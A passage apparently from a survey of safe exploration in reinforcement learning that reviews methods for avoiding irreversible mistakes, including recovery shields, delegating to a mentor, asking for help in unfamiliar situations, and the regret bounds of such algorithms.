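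In practice this knowledge often comes from similar states. Moldovan and Abbeel say that learning about an action before taking it is critical for safety, and that this requires beliefs that link different states. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, a simulated rover infers from nearby measurements whether unvisited terrain is safe. It explored the area around a crater without going in, and covered over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that didn't require a way back soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. Another that required a way back but ignored safety concluded that every state was reachable. E3 can't make such inferences because it treats every state and action as unrelated to the others.

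A more recent method limits how long the return may take, which δ-safety does not. The shield in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) estimates the discounted probability that a recovery controller can return the agent to its starting states, and overrides the agent's chosen action if that probability falls below a threshold. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate for a broken machine would be p/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)), which is 0.50 at p = 0.01, about 0.01 at p = 0.0001, and 0 at p = 0. Unlike the return mixing time, the estimate changes smoothly as recovery becomes impossible. But it relies on an oracle that labels the irreversible states, so the agent still needs outside information about where the traps are.

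### Asking a mentor

A mentor who knows which button is safe can solve the two-world problem by telling the agent which one it is. In a small MDP, the agent can limit itself to actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* uses this rule. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent's return approaches the optimum from its initial state. This result doesn't assume that mistakes are recoverable.

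This doesn't work when the agent never sees the same state twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study that case in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, with safety as the only goal. The agent faces a sequence of situations, and each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The goal is for the product of these probabilities to be nearly as high as the mentor's, while the agent asks the mentor for help on a shrinking fraction of steps. They assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

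The first theorem shows that, under local generalization alone, an agent that asks this rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong half the time. If each wrong action carries an average risk of 0.000025, the agent survives with a probability of only about 0.00001.

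The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary prediction. The algorithm predicts the mentor's action and usually takes it. It asks the mentor instead when the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the predicted action. Prediction keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm each mistake can do. As the run gets longer, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the fraction of steps with a question both go to zero.

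Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no reset. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* answers yes, under similar assumptions. If situations have n dimensions, both the regret over T steps and the number of questions are of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

up to logarithmic and other factors. The regret compares the agent with the mentor when each starts from the same state and then follows its own path, so a permanent breakdown counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

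The proof relies on the fact that a single wrong move can lose at most about T units of reward. The total probability of harmful departures from the mentor's path is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, and multiplying it by T gives the bound. The bound contains no mixing time because the agent and the mentor collect reward over the same number of steps from the same start. The agent doesn't need to recover quickly, but the benchmark is now only as good as the mentor. In the jackpot world, a mentor who always presses the left button would leave the agent at 0.5 forever.

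The rates are slow. Ignoring constants, an agent with n = 1 would ask for help on about 3% of a million steps, but with n = 10 it would ask on about 53%. Getting down to 1% with n = 10 would take 10⁴⁴ steps. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and the paper describes it as not ready for practical use.

Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, can do better than its mentor. It maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs but leaves exploration to the mentor, deferring more often when it expects to learn more. If the environment is computable, the mentor's policy is among those the agent considers, and the discounting horizon is bounded, then Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero. In the long run, its value is at least that of following the mentor from its current position. In simulated 10 × 10 grids with permanent traps, Mentee deferred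 on about 7% of steps and earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents and its mentor, who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this guarantee. Mentee explores as safely as its mentor, but it may still enter a trap while exploiting if its beliefs generalize badly. Since the comparison starts from Mentee's current position, a trap it has already entered doesn't count against it.

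*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) narrows that gap with a pessimistic version of AIXI that defers to one or more mentors. Its regret against the best mentor is of order $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, and it never takes a simple unsafe action that the mentors would never take. An action is simple if a short program could recognize when it happens. The first press of the right button is simple in this sense, so only a mentor could make it. The safety guarantee doesn't cover harmful sequences that only a long program could recognize.
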